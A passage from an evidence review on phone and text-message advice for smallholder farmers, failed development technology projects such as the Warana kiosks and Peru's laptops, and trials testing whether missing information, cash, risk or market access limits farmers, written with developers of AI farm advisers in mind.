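This is weak evidence that the advice was worthless. Farmers who had used the service for two years bid 18 rupees more than the control group's average of 72, so experience had made them value it more. Farmers might also bid little for useful advice because they can't judge its quality before buying and can get it free from a neighbour who subscribes. The 2019 review by Fabregas and colleagues describes a similar problem with soil tests in western Kenya. No individual farmer would pay the full cost of a test, although the farmers in the area together valued its results at more than that.

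The cost per farmer also falls as a service grows. A similar service in the Indian state of Odisha has almost 600,000 farmers and costs about $2 per farmer per year.

Even at the trial's cost of about 600 rupees a year, Avaaj Otalo would pay for itself by raising a farmer's annual profit by just under half a percent. The confidence interval for its effect on profit runs from a loss of about 5,000 rupees to a gain of about 8,800, so the results are consistent with both a service worth fourteen times its cost and one that lowers profit.

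### Text messages

Text messages are cheaper still, and researchers have tried them on many more farmers. The results look contradictory at first.

The best result comes from a trial with sugarcane growers in western Kenya, described in a preliminary draft, *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues, 2014). The researchers worked with a company that supplies farmers with inputs on credit and buys their cane. In a trial covering 2,327 plots, they randomly chose fields whose farmers would be offered text messages reminding them of a job when it was due. One message told the farmer that it was 12 weeks since planting, that the plot might have weeds by now, and to weed it that week.

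Yields rose by 8% on average on plots whose farmers were offered the messages, including the roughly one third who never signed up. For those who did, the researchers estimate a gain of 11.5%. The yields come from the company's records, so they don't depend on farmers remembering correctly or saying what they think researchers want to hear. The messages cost about 30 cents per plot, and Casaburi and colleagues estimate that they earned the farmer an extra $54.

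The gains were concentrated among farmers who had no recent training and little contact with company staff, as one would expect if farmers learned something useful from the messages. The researchers also mention that texts from the company may have worked by making farmers feel watched. A second trial with sugarcane farmers found no statistically significant effect. These farmers already had fertiliser on credit and a guaranteed buyer, which most smallholders don't.

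Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that texted Indian farmers the weather, crop prices and advice, did worse. Cole and Fernando cite a 2012 study by Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten, who did not find that the messages changed how farmers grew their crops. Price information did help Indian fishermen described in the 2019 review by Fabregas and colleagues. The fishermen used mobile phones to compare prices while still at sea, then took their catch to the market that paid most, and their profits rose by 8%. Many farmers may have no practical way to switch markets like this, however good their information.

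Differences like these have led reviewers to call the evidence on phone advice mixed. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, think much of the variation may be due to chance. They analysed six trials in Kenya and Rwanda with 128,000 farmers in total. A Kenyan government agency, a pair of non-profits and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farm inputs on credit, ran the programmes. All six encouraged farmers to try agricultural lime, a powder that reduces soil acidity, and four also recommended particular fertilisers.

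Across the six trials, the messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). This figure is an odds ratio, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of farmers would have bought lime without the messages, their odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 0.136, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%, so about two more farmers in every hundred would buy lime.

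A developer who had run only the smallest trial might have wrongly concluded that texts don't work. That trial, of the government agency's programme, had 773 farmers. Its odds ratio for lime was 0.87, which suggests that the messages discouraged farmers from using it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.42, so the true effect could easily have been the same as in the other trials.

Fabregas and colleagues measured purchases from One Acre Fund's order books and from discount coupons that farmers redeemed in shops. In the four trials where they also surveyed farmers, the effect on lime appeared larger in the survey than in the purchase data. Some of the gap may be real, since people could have bought lime without using a coupon. But in one trial, 17% of the farmers who reported using lime without redeeming a coupon named a shop that hadn't stocked it, compared with 9% of the rest.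 This is a reason to be more doubtful about Avaaj Otalo's effects on seeds and pesticides too, since that evidence came from surveys.

None of the six trials measured harvests, so Fabregas and colleagues combine the extra purchases with results from test plots. They estimate that a large programme could return $46 for every dollar it spends on sending messages. The ratio is high mainly because the messages cost almost nothing. The benefit is about 32 cents per farmer per season, 25 from lime and 7 from fertiliser.

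The ratio also leaves out the fixed costs of designing and running the programme. If these were $100,000 a season, the programme would need more than 300,000 farmers to break even. If an adviser costs more per farmer than a few texts, its developer needs a bigger effect or another reason to build it.

### Pooling the trials

The best available summary of the effect on harvests is still the 2019 review by Fabregas and colleagues, which combined eight estimates from six studies and found that digital advice raised yields by about 4% (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 8%). Four of the estimates are for advice given only by phone, two from the Kenyan sugarcane trials and two from Avaaj Otalo (one for each season). The other four involve someone visiting the farmer, for example to show videos to maize and rice growers in Uganda or to give Nigerian rice farmers personalised advice. The gains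 were no larger with a visit than without one.

Video can show a farmer how to do something that a text can only describe. Fabregas and colleagues cite a 2021 study in Uganda by Bjorn Van Campenhout and others, in which videos raised the share of farmers using chemical fertiliser by 5 percentage points. That is more than the 2 points from texts, but it still means that only a small minority of farmers changed what they did.

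The 4% figure covers yields rather than profits, because most of the studies had too little information about costs, and it combines very different services. Cole and Fernando use it to estimate what Avaaj Otalo might be worth, and conclude that a 4% rise in yields would leave a farmer about $77 better off after paying for the extra inputs. This is partly circular, since two of the eight estimates behind the 4% figure come from Avaaj Otalo. The Avaaj Otalo trial's own best estimate for cotton was a gain of less than half a percent.

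I would still take 4% as a reasonable first guess for a new adviser of this kind, and plan for the possibility that the true figure is zero.

### Which messages did best

Several of these trials also compared versions of the same service, which is more useful to a designer than the averages.

| What the designers added | What happened |
|---|---|
| A second text with the same message | Slightly more farmers bought the input |
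| Further repeats in the same season | No detectable extra effect |
| The same advice again next season | The effect on purchases continued |
| Details about the acidity of local soil | No detectable extra purchases |
| Appeals to urgency, neighbours or family | No consistent improvement |
| A phone call from a field officer | More farmers had heard of lime, but no more bought it |
| A yearly training session (Avaaj Otalo) | Almost no difference |

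Repeating the messages was the only addition that clearly helped. Most of the effect seems to have disappeared by the season after the texts stopped, and farmers who already knew about lime responded about as much as those who didn't. If the texts had worked mainly by teaching farmers something new, the effect should have lasted and been largest among those who knew least. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that the texts worked partly by reminding farmers of a decision at the right moment. The sugarcane messages, which had the largest effect on yields, were also reminders of jobs that were due.

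This counts against the hope that a language model will do better by tailoring its advice, though the tailoring in these trials was very limited. The more detailed texts gave figures for a whole area's soil and did not account for whether a particular farmer had cash or labour to spare. The trials didn't test the advice a model could give if it asked about those things.

A chatbot would also need farmers to start a conversation. One Acre Fund gave farmers who got its texts a free number for questions about lime, and fewer than 1% used it. In another of the programmes, only 13% asked for a call when a text offered one. Avaaj Otalo was used far more, perhaps because it rang farmers every week and covered everything they grew. Even there, the busiest tenth of users accounted for 70% of the time farmers spent calling in. A chatbot that waits for questions may serve only a small group of enthusiasts.

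One Acre Fund also tried paying its field officers half a dollar for each farmer who bought lime. This raised the share of farmers who bought it by 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 points from texts. It cost about $1.88 for each extra farmer who tried lime, not much more than the $1.50 for texts. An officer on commission has the same reason to oversell as the pesticide dealers do. But if the advice is sound, texts alone won't get many people to act on it.

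Farmers can also use phones to send information back. The Kenyan sugar company often delivered fertiliser late, and its managers didn't always know. Casaburi and colleagues tested a hotline where farmers could report late deliveries, in a trial that covered 8,414 plots. Late deliveries fell by about a fifth. Only about 13% of the farmers with access complained, but the company delivers to a whole field at once, so one complaint could get fertiliser to all the neighbours. Deliveries also became more punctual for farmers in the same fields who had never registered a phone number.

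## Failed technology projects and the signs their builders missed

The Kenyan hotline addressed a single problem that farmers clearly had. Many earlier projects gave villagers a computer and a long list of possible uses, most of which they often ignored. Developers of AI advisers can learn from these projects which encouraging figures to distrust.

### The Warana kiosks

In the late 1990s, the Indian government started a project that put computer kiosks in 70 villages around Warana, a sugarcane-growing region in Maharashtra. It cost $600,000, according to Time's *Development*, an early magazine report. The builders thought farmers lacked almost every kind of information. Warana Power's *Warana Wired Village project* lists aims including farming, medical and educational information, distance teaching, a mapping system for land records, and access to "the world's knowledge" through the internet.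 Farmers would also get market prices and a daily weather forecast, and the local cooperative would run more efficiently.

Farmers mainly wanted to know how much cane the sugar factory had processed. At harvest, they send their cane to the cooperative and get a report of this amount, which presumably affects what the cooperative pays them. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, farmers used to visit the central office for this report, but the kiosks let them request it through an operator in their own village and receive it in a day or two.

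*A Case Study on The Warana Wired Village Project* (2011) reports that each kiosk drew 30 to 100 farmers a day, and the builders could also point to the 70 villages they had connected. But these figures didn't show why people came. A farmer checking on a load of cane counted as one visitor, as would a farmer looking up medical advice. A simple log of requests would have separated the two within weeks. Meanwhile, some kiosk operators were saving data on floppy disks and sending them to the sugar offices because they couldn't afford the phone bills.

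After seven years the project had met only a fraction of its goals, and it was expensive to maintain. Researchers at Microsoft Research India then tried replacing the computers with mobile phones, so that farmers could request the same records by text message. *Warana Unwired* (Veeraraghavan, Yasodhar and Toyama, 2009) describes the pilot as a success that cut the cooperative's costs. *SMS/Handy ersetzt PC-Infrastruktur* (Basic, 2007) relayed early figures that 1,238 farmers had sent 6,000 messages, 80% of which were requests for sugarcane output data.

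That is nearly five messages per farmer, which is better evidence of a real need than a count of visitors. It doesn't show how much of the old kiosk traffic was about sugar, because the researchers built the text service around the cooperative's records. Helping the cooperative was one of the project's original aims, so the use of those records was no accident. The builders had one good idea, but for years they used an expensive computer network to deliver it along with several weaker ones.

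### Telecentres

Warana's kiosks were telecentres, shared computer centres that a community or business runs to bring services to an area. By 2007, India had about 15,000 rural telecentres. *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks* (Kuriyan and Toyama, 2007) brings together three years of research in India, Ghana and Kenya. The research included surveys of 300 kiosks, and software recorded what people did at 13 of them.

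Supporters hoped that villagers would use telecentres for health, banking, farming and dealing with the government. At some kiosks that offered a range of services, development services like these made up less than 10% of use in total. People were much keener on digital photography, desktop publishing and games.

Share of use is a crude measure of value, because one visit that saves a crop may matter more to a family than a hundred visits to play games. Kuriyan and Toyama also report fairly heavy use of development services at kiosks that offered and advertised them regularly. Still, overall use of the kiosks was far from what the funders thought they were paying for.

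The funder of Namma Dhwani, a community radio station and kiosk in the state of Karnataka, wanted talk programmes about development and insisted on community participation. When residents took part, most asked for Tamil-language music. By 2007 the funder had withdrawn. Only the group that made the development programmes listened to them, and it scheduled them between music and quizzes.

Whether this is a failure depends on whose aims count. Ratan and Bailur (2007) separate two meanings of "development", improving people's welfare and giving them more power to choose, and argue that the two can conflict. A villager who pays for a wedding photograph has made a choice and benefited from it, but the funder has not got the better harvests it wanted.

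According to *Case Studies*, a chapter in an Indian report on the country's readiness for such technology, most assessments of these projects concentrated too much on numbers, such as how many people had access, and too little on people's livelihoods. A project in the Madurai district of Tamil Nadu had 39 kiosks in June 2003, when researchers studied it for *Social Diffusion of Telecenters*. Many had been open for well over a year, but only a small percentage of villagers used them. A year later the project had 77 kiosks, so an assessment based on the number of kiosks would have made it look successful.

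The telecentres that lasted were mostly less ambitious. Kuriyan and Toyama identify four types that seemed able to sustain themselves: computer schools, ordinary internet cafés, photo shops and offices for government paperwork. The paperwork offices did far better if the government closed every other way of getting the same service, so a queue outside one is poor evidence that people prefer it. Other kiosks stopped serving the public. Down To Earth's *How enabling is ICT* quotes an official from one Indian project who admits that about ten village kiosks had become private property and that the computers in village assemblies were unused, adding that "they just wanted subsidised hardware".

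### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a non-profit that Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded, set out to give children in poor countries cheap, sturdy laptops of their own. Its supporters believed that children would learn a great deal by exploring with them, even where teaching was poor. Peru's government began putting the laptops into rural primary schools on a large scale in 2009. Unlike the kiosk projects, this one was tested in a randomised trial.

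*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) used data collected from 318 schools after 15 months of the programme. The programme had raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18, so delivery had gone almost perfectly. Children used computers more at school and at home, but their test scores in maths and language did not detectably improve.

Benefits to schooling can take years to appear. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) looked for them in ten years of records from 531 schools. They found no significant effect on academic performance or on whether students finished primary or secondary school or went to university. They also found some evidence that the laptops slowed children's progress from one grade to the next.

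The children got better at using computers, which may be worth something, since computer classes were among the few things that customers at rural kiosks would pay well for. But their general cognitive skills didn't improve. Although teachers received some training, their own digital skills didn't improve, and they made little use of the laptops in class. Officials could not have noticed this by counting laptops, but they might have by visiting a few lessons.

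Technology has raised school results in other developing countries. According to the Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, those gains often came from structured programmes, such as after-school sessions that combined extra teaching time with guided learning. Gains from such programmes can't be credited to the computers alone, because the children also got more teaching.

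### A poor fit or missing capacity?

Richard Heeks, a researcher at the University of Manchester, blames such failures on the gap between designers' assumptions and actual conditions. In *eGovernment in Africa*, Heeks (2003) compares design with reality on seven points: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money. A developer rates each gap low, medium or high, and the project is more likely to fail when the gaps are larger.

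Heeks describes a fisheries ministry in East Africa that got a scientific information system to help it plan. The designers assumed that officials based decisions on formal evidence, but the officials relied on informal information, gut feeling and politics, and they ignored the system's output. Johannesburg's council, by contrast, succeeded with an internal website that gave staff information they wanted and ran mostly on equipment the council already had.

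Heeks doesn't recommend closing the gap completely, because a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing. More ambitious projects can do more good but are also more likely to fail.

Kentaro Toyama, who worked on both the Warana phones and the kiosk review, argues in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have, but can't replace either. For example, a tool that makes teaching 20% more effective would add 2 points in a school where children gain 10 points a year on a test, but only 0.4 in a school where they gain 2. Giving both schools the tool would therefore widen the gap between them.

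Both accounts fit Warana. Heeks's fits because the design relied on connections that were slow and expensive for the kiosks, and phones later suited the place better. Toyama's fits because a working cooperative already kept the records and had a reason to share them. The harvester queue may be an exception to Toyama's account. Time reported that the cooperative in the village of Pokhale had a single harvester, which bigger and more influential farmers usually monopolised, and that the network was easing farmers' anxiety about getting their cane cut in time. If the network made the queue fairer, it weakened an advantage the bigger farmers already had. But the evidence for this is weak, since it comes from a magazine report in the project's early days.

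The evidence from telecentres also supports both sides. Heeks describes touch-screen kiosks in rural South Africa that people liked at first but stopped using because the content was neither local nor up to date. The government removed them within a year. This was a gap in information that better content might have closed. But Kuriyan and Toyama credit energetic, enterprising operators for nearly all the successful kiosks, and report that most users were fairly well-off, educated young men. This looks like amplification, but a visiting researcher will naturally see an operator as enterprising when the kiosk is doing well. Successful operators were also often willing to subsidize the kiosk with money from another business, which may explain some of their success.

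Peru's laptop program is a weaker test of Toyama's claim than it seems. The laptops clearly didn't replace good teaching. But if technology amplifies what a school already does, the better schools should have gained more than the worse ones, and an average across all the schools can't show whether they did.

Two of the trials from earlier sections test Toyama's claim about amplification more directly. The AI business adviser in Kenya hurt the weaker businesses and may have helped the stronger ones, much as Toyama would expect, but the text reminders to Kenyan sugarcane growers helped those with the least training most. This may be because acting on a reminder takes less skill than picking the best of several suggestions. If so, developers can reduce amplification by giving advice that takes less skill to use.

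Heeks and Toyama disagree most about the remedy. Heeks would change the project. In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, he argues that local people can narrow the gaps by adapting and improvising. Toyama would start with the people, by finding a school or cooperative that already does good work and using technology to help it do more, or by investing in training and mentoring where no such institution exists. Their views overlap, because Heeks counts skills and values among the seven gaps. But if a chatbot were failing, a developer following Heeks would rewrite its advice for local conditions, while one following Toyama would look for a better partner to deliver it.

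A later review gives some support to starting with the design. Kissaka, of the University of Dar es Salaam, and colleagues studied published accounts of failed government systems in developing countries and found that the most common cause was poor work on requirements, the step of working out what a system has to do. But they used Heeks's model for the analysis, so they were always likely to find gaps. Gaps and a lack of capacity are also easy to find once a project has failed. A developer who rates both before launch can at least check later whether the ratings were accurate.

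### How often do these projects fail?

Most of the commonly cited failure rates for ICT4D projects (70%, 80% or 85%) trace back to two sources, neither of which measured ICT4D as a whole.

The 85% failure rate comes from Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, which covers computer systems for governments, not kiosks or farm advice. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes the 2003 estimate as 35% total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. A total failure never runs, or its users abandon it at once. A partial failure misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. This category is very broad and would include Warana, even though farmers got their sugar records.

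These numbers are educated guesses. A University of Manchester briefing calls an earlier figure of up to 80% a "guesstimate", and Heeks concedes that the evidence "is not strong". One survey of eleven government projects in Africa found two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes. Even if those eleven were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 24%, which would still leave about a 5% chance (0.76^11) of seeing no successes. *Digital government in developing countries* says, citing a World Bank report, that fewer than 20% of such projects succeed. That is so close to Heeks's 15% that it may not be independent evidence.

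The 70% figure comes from *Capturing Technology for Development*, a 2011 report by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group covering $4.2 billion of support. The report found that only 30% of projects aimed directly at extending access to poor or underserved people had met their objectives. Other types of project had very different results.

| What the World Bank Group supported | Share that met its aims |
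|---|---|
| Access for poor or underserved people | 30% |
| Reform of telecoms rules and policy | 60% |
| Technology in projects on governance and public services | Nearly 60%, including some still expected to |
| Investment in telecoms companies | About 75% |
| Investment in local IT companies | About 25% |

Some of the access projects failed because conditions had improved without them. Of the 24, 11 had missed their objectives or been cancelled, two had fully succeeded and four were still at an early stage. In seven cases the Bank's money was no longer needed, either because private phone companies had expanded or because governments had their own funds. In Guatemala, a $15.7 million plan to extend services to rural areas was delayed by bureaucracy while the country went from 8 million mobile subscribers to 18 million, and the government then dropped it. The plan counts as a failure, though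 many of the people it aimed to reach probably had phones by then.

The figure soon lost its context. Vota's *A Great Success* (2011) put the "70% failure rate" in a headline but specified that it was for projects to increase internet access. Rhodes University's *High Tech for Rural Development Actually Bridging the Divide?* gives it as the failure rate of the World Bank's ICT for development projects in general. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012) records a similar dispute, in which Rohan Samarajiva pointed out that the evaluators had criticised the targeted efforts, not everything the Bank did.

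David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, objected to the evaluators' method, which mostly compared projects with their own stated objectives rather than with what would have happened without them. The evaluators credited reforms in Armenia with raising mobile use from 10% to 85% in four years, at a time when mobile phones were spreading quickly anyway. A project can meet its target because of changes it didn't cause, and it can also do a lot of good without meeting its target.

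It is therefore reasonable to expect a new project to miss some of its main goals, but nobody can calculate its chances from these percentages. Projects in rich countries also miss their goals. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* classes the British health service's £12.4 billion computer programme as a partial failure, but says people might judge it a success years later.

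### Warning signs

The builders of these projects could have noticed most of their problems early. Four signs are worth looking for in the first months of a new service.

- The team reports registrations, installations or deliveries and has no figure for repeat use. Peru is the clearest case, with more than one computer per child and little use of them in lessons. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a large number of sign-ups with no count of how many farmers came back the following month.
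- The supplier or funder chose the content. Namma Dhwani's funder wanted talk radio for people who wanted music. A developer can check by comparing the topics the team prepared with the ones users bring up unprompted.
- Users flock to one feature that the builders hadn't counted on, as they did to digital photography at some telecentres. A planned feature that draws most of the use deserves the same attention. Warana's sugar records were part of the plan from the start, but only one item on a long list. Either pattern can be good news, because the builders may have found a real need that they could meet far more cheaply, as the text messages did in Warana.
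- Demand disappears when the service stops being free. The telecentres come closest to showing this, since many customers resisted paying for each transaction, although none of the three cases followed the same users before and after a charge. Refusing to pay doesn't prove that a service is worthless, as the low bids for Avaaj Otalo showed, but telecentre customers did pay for computer lessons and wedding photographs. If people pay for those and not for the advice, the developer should find out why before adding more of it.

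## Testing whether missing information is the obstacle

Many of the builders in the last section assumed that people lacked information. A developer can test this assumption in an afternoon, before writing any code, by choosing a question the adviser would answer and asking the intended users what they would do differently tomorrow if they had a perfect, free answer and fully believed it.

Suppose a farmer learns for certain that her soil lacks sulphur and that a bag of ammonium sulphate would more than pay for itself. If she says she'd buy one on market day, missing information was the obstacle. If she says she'd have to wait until she has money after the harvest, or that no shop nearby sells it, even a perfect answer would change nothing, and the developer needs to find the binding constraint. The farmer with the armyworm was in this position, and Pethe comments that "expertise has never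 been the only constraint".

What people say they would do is only a rough guide to what they will do, and experts guess wrong too. The researchers who developed SoilDoc, a soil-testing kit, expected information by itself to be "empowering and transformative" for Tanzanian farmers, according to UC Davis, but their own trial proved them wrong. So a developer should also try supplying the answer, for example by having an agronomist give thirty farmers the best advice available and return two weeks later to see what they did with it. If a good agronomist's advice, given in person, doesn't change what the farmers do, a chatbot's advice probably won't either.

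### What else could be in the way

*Information, Market Access and Risk* (Udry, 2019) lists many obstacles that hold back African smallholders, including poor access to finance, insecure land rights, unreliable labour markets and too little competition among buyers. The table gives the main possible obstacles and a sign that would point to each.

| Possible constraint | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
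| Cash | Farmers buy the input just after harvest, or with a voucher, but not at planting time |
| Inputs | Farmers have the money, but the shops don't stock the product or get it too late |
| Labour | Farmers follow advice that costs money and skip advice that takes days of work |
| Buyers | Farmers sell to the same trader whatever the price is elsewhere |
| Risk | Farmers with savings won't invest them, but will once they have insurance |
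| Land rights | Farmers improve the soil on plots they own and not on plots they rent |

Some of these signs are easy to check. A developer could learn from shopkeepers in northern Ghana that subsidised fertiliser tends to arrive after the recommended time for applying it. Other signs are ambiguous. A farmer who buys no fertiliser at planting time may have no cash, or may have some and be afraid of losing it in a drought. Researchers can't tell which by watching her, so they run experiments.

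### The factorial trial

A factorial trial tests two kinds of help at once. Researchers randomly assign people to get information, another form of help such as a voucher, both, or neither. If people lack only information, the information will work with or without the voucher. If they lack only cash, the voucher will work and the information will add nothing. If they lack both, only the people who get both will change what they do, and separate trials of information and vouchers would each have shown no effect.

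The extra effect of combining the two is called the *interaction*:

interaction = (both − voucher only) − (advice only − neither)

The first bracket is the effect of the advice on people who have a voucher, and the second is its effect on people who don't. The drawback is that measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect of the advice takes about four times as many people, because the interaction is a difference between two differences.

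### Soil advice and vouchers in Tanzania

*The joint effects of information and financing constraints on technology adoption* (Harou et al., 2022) reports a trial of this kind with maize farmers in the Morogoro region of Tanzania. One group got a soil test of their main maize plot and a card that explained what the soil lacked and which fertilisers to buy. A second group got a voucher worth about $40, enough to follow most of the recommendations on half an acre. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

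Fewer than 1% of the farmers used fertiliser at the start, according to UC Davis' *Increasing Maize Yields with Soil Testing and Subsidies in Tanzania*. Only farmers with vouchers went on to buy more, so the share of buyers must have stayed close to zero in the two groups without vouchers.

| Share of farmers who bought fertiliser | No voucher | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No soil advice | About 0% | 31% |
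| Soil advice | About 0% | 92% |

The interaction is therefore about 61 percentage points. Anyone who tested the soil advice by itself would have concluded that it was useless, yet it tripled the number of buyers among farmers who had a voucher. Harou and Tamim (2024), in *Technology adoption and farmer beliefs*, similarly found that farmers who learned from the test that their soil was good were more likely to apply fertiliser, but only if they had a voucher.

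Supply wasn't the obstacle, because fertiliser dealers came to the farmers in every group and everyone got a phone call about it. In that year's drought, farmers who got only one kind of help, or neither, harvested about 30% less maize than before, while those who got both lost less. Harou and colleagues put the benefit, after the full cost of the fertiliser and the soil test, at about seven days' wages, but the UC Davis summary gives the figure as 21 days.

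The yield gain is less certain than the change in what farmers bought. In *Relaxing Credit and Information Constraints*, Tamim, Harou and colleagues (2022) later estimated the same harvests from satellite images and found no average gain for any group. They still trust the original result, partly because satellite estimates are poor for small plots with mixed crops and because the farmers had to recall their plot boundaries three years later.

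Tamim and colleagues also went back to 920 of the 1,050 households in 2019, three years after the vouchers stopped. The farmers who had received both kinds of help were using as little fertiliser as they had at the start. By then the researchers had given everyone else their soil results, and that hadn't raised fertiliser use either. They conclude that farmers couldn't afford fertiliser even when they knew which kind to buy and that it was profitable.

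This is probably right, but a voucher relieves a shortage of cash and also removes a risk, because a farmer who uses a gift can't lose her own money if the rains fail. Seven days' wages is a small reward for $40 spent months before an uncertain harvest, and some farmers may have had the money and sensibly kept it. The number of farmers still growing maize on the plot that the researchers tested also fell, from 822 in 2016 to 416 in 2019.

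### The same idea in Malawi

*Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 2,034 households in Malawi. Soil advice alone changed none of the measured outcomes. With a voucher worth about $100, farmers used about 30 kg more fertiliser on the tested plot, and yields rose by a fifth to a third, depending on the measure.

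The farmers mostly ignored the soil test, although this case is otherwise similar to Tanzania. They spent the vouchers on urea and a standard compound fertiliser in almost equal amounts, the same mix that the government's subsidy programme hands out. Hardly anyone bought the lime or potassium that the tests recommended. In Tanzania, by contrast, half of the farmers with advice and a voucher used ammonium sulphate, compared with 4% of those with only a voucher.

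Assefa and colleagues can't say exactly how much the advice contributed, because no group got a voucher without advice. The farmers' purchases suggest that it contributed very little. The researchers also can't tell whether the shops didn't stock the recommended products or the farmers distrusted advice that departed from the package they knew. The Tanzanian farmers had hardly used fertiliser before, so they had no established habit to change. Dealers also came to them, whereas the Malawian voucher was for the nearest branch of one chain of shops. A developer who adds credit to an adviser should therefore first check that the shop sells what the adviser will recommend.

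### Extension, inputs and insurance in northern Ghana

Offering farmers insurance can show whether fear of loss or lack of cash is holding them back, which a voucher can't do. Karlan, Osei and colleagues, in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (2014), gave farmers in northern Ghana cash grants, rainfall insurance or both. Risk was the bigger obstacle, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Examining Underinvestment in Agriculture*, because farmers with insurance spent more on chemicals, ploughing and labour. But their profits didn't rise. Perhaps they spent the money on the wrong things or couldn't get good inputs in time.

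Udry, Karlan and others tested this in a second trial, with 3,240 households in 162 communities over three seasons. Udry's draft report describes three main kinds of help:

- A trained neighbour visited farmers every week for about 30 weeks a year with short videos on a phone or tablet, chosen according to what the farmer was doing at the time. In the last year, these became group meetings.
- Local retailers sold seed, fertiliser and other supplies in the village at market prices, with free delivery, several times a year.
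- Half of the households got free insurance against drought, and everyone else could buy it.

The visits taught farmers a little. They raised scores on a quiz about the material by 0.17 standard deviations. Farmers with visits got 58.1% of the answers right, and those without got 56.4%. Some farmers without visits had learned the lessons from neighbours, so the true effect is a little larger.

Practices changed more than the quiz scores did. The share of farmers who tested whether their seed would germinate rose by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 22%. Farmers also planted in rows more often. Fieldworkers looked for signs of these practices in the fields, and what they saw mostly matched what farmers reported. The exception was fertiliser. Farmers with visits reported using more, but fieldworkers found fewer of the bags.

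None of this raised the value of the harvest. The estimated effect is a loss of 5 cedis (standard error 113) on a starting value of 6,154, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.7% to +3.5%. Farmers spent 3% less for the same harvest, partly because they cultivated slightly less land, and profits may have risen a little as a result.

This failure differs from the one in Tanzania because the Ghanaian farmers could act on the advice. Many did, but they gained little from it. So the question about what users would do differently tomorrow needs a follow-up question about whether they would gain from doing it. Weather forecasts had a similar result in the same trial. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, farmers used them to choose days for planting and spraying, but there was no detectable change in overall profits after a year.

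The deliveries of inputs did better, raising profits by 238 cedis (standard error 102). They were meant to increase the use of fertiliser and pesticide, but farmers didn't buy more of either. Profits rose because farmers unexpectedly used less labour. Half of the cost saving came from the family working less, which the researchers valued at local wages, so much of the profit was time rather than money. Udry can't explain the result, and the team had already stopped the deliveries after two seasons because farmers were neither harvesting more nor using more chemicals.

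Free insurance made no detectable difference this time, even when the team gave some households enough to cover 42 acres. The policy was less generous than the earlier trial's because it didn't cover floods, and its only payout reached farmers about six weeks late. The two trials led to opposite conclusions about insurance in the same region. A developer who tests one version of a remedy and sees no effect has learned that this version doesn't work, but can't conclude that the constraint is absent.

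### When a market price is worth knowing

Partway through the Ghanaian trial, the researchers saw that farmers were learning more without earning more, and wondered whether a lack of market price information was the obstacle. They began texting some farmers the prices of maize and groundnuts at six markets. Advisers would naturally offer this information, and whether it helps seems to depend on whether the farmer can sell elsewhere.

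The success story comes from the Indian state of Kerala, where Robert Jensen studied fishermen who earned more by comparing prices on their phones. *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* (Vota, 2026) adds that 30% to 40% of the fishermen began selling outside their local market. In 2016, Vota had called the Kerala story "the largest lie in ICT4D", arguing that licences and debts to auctioneers tied fishermen to one landing place. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell did fieldwork among the fishermen and found that Jensen's results held in the north of the state, where fishermen could choose among markets, but generally not in the south, where credit tied them to one.

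In an invented example, a fisherman's local beach pays 10 rupees a kilo. A beach along the coast pays 6 on half of all days and 16 on the other half, and the fuel to get there costs 1 rupee per kilo. Without a phone, a fisherman who always goes there averages (6 + 16)/2 − 1 = 10, the same as selling locally. With a phone, he can check prices first and go only when the other beach pays 16, so he averages (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5. If he has to sell to the auctioneer who lent him the money for his boat, he gets 10 with or without the phone.

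Vota reports that Sandip Mitra and colleagues told potato farmers in randomly chosen villages in West Bengal the wholesale price of potatoes, but the average price the farmers received did not change. The farmers sold to village middlemen who competed only with other middlemen, so a farmer who knew that the trader was underpaying still had nobody better to sell to.

Sellers don't always have to travel to benefit from knowing prices in other markets. *Transaction Costs, Information Technologies, and the Choice of Marketplace among Farmers*, a study of northern Ghana, suggests that farmers there may use prices from distant markets to bargain harder in nearby ones. But this should work only if the trader believes the farmer could sell elsewhere.

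The evidence from Niger is harder to interpret. *Can Mobile Phones Improve Agricultural Outcomes?* (Aker and Ksoll, 2015) studies a charity's adult literacy classes in 113 villages. In about half of the villages, chosen at random, the charity also taught students to use a simple mobile phone and provided one phone for every five students to share. Households in the phone villages grew 0.34 more kinds of crop, on an average of about 5.6, and were 9 percentage points more likely to grow okra, a cash crop that women grow, but they did not sell larger quantities or get better prices.

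Aker and Ksoll suggest that other problems with markets and credit may be to blame, which is plausible in a country where farmers live on average 10 km from a weekly market and only 8% of roads have a hard surface. But they also found no sign that farmers were using the phones to get prices, so the trial is little evidence of what price information would do. Reuters Market Light did text prices to Indian farmers, and Aker and Ksoll report that this didn't raise what the farmers earned for their crops either.

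If the problem is a lack of buyers, a developer could try to bring in more. The Indian state of Karnataka set up an online platform that let outside traders bid in its markets. Retsef Levi and colleagues, whom Vota cites, found that the platform raised the price of rice by 5%. They calculate that farmers' profits rose by a much larger percentage because their margins are so thin. One of the researchers worked for the platform's operator. Prices for cotton and two kinds of pulse didn't change, partly because a few traders still controlled the trade in those crops.

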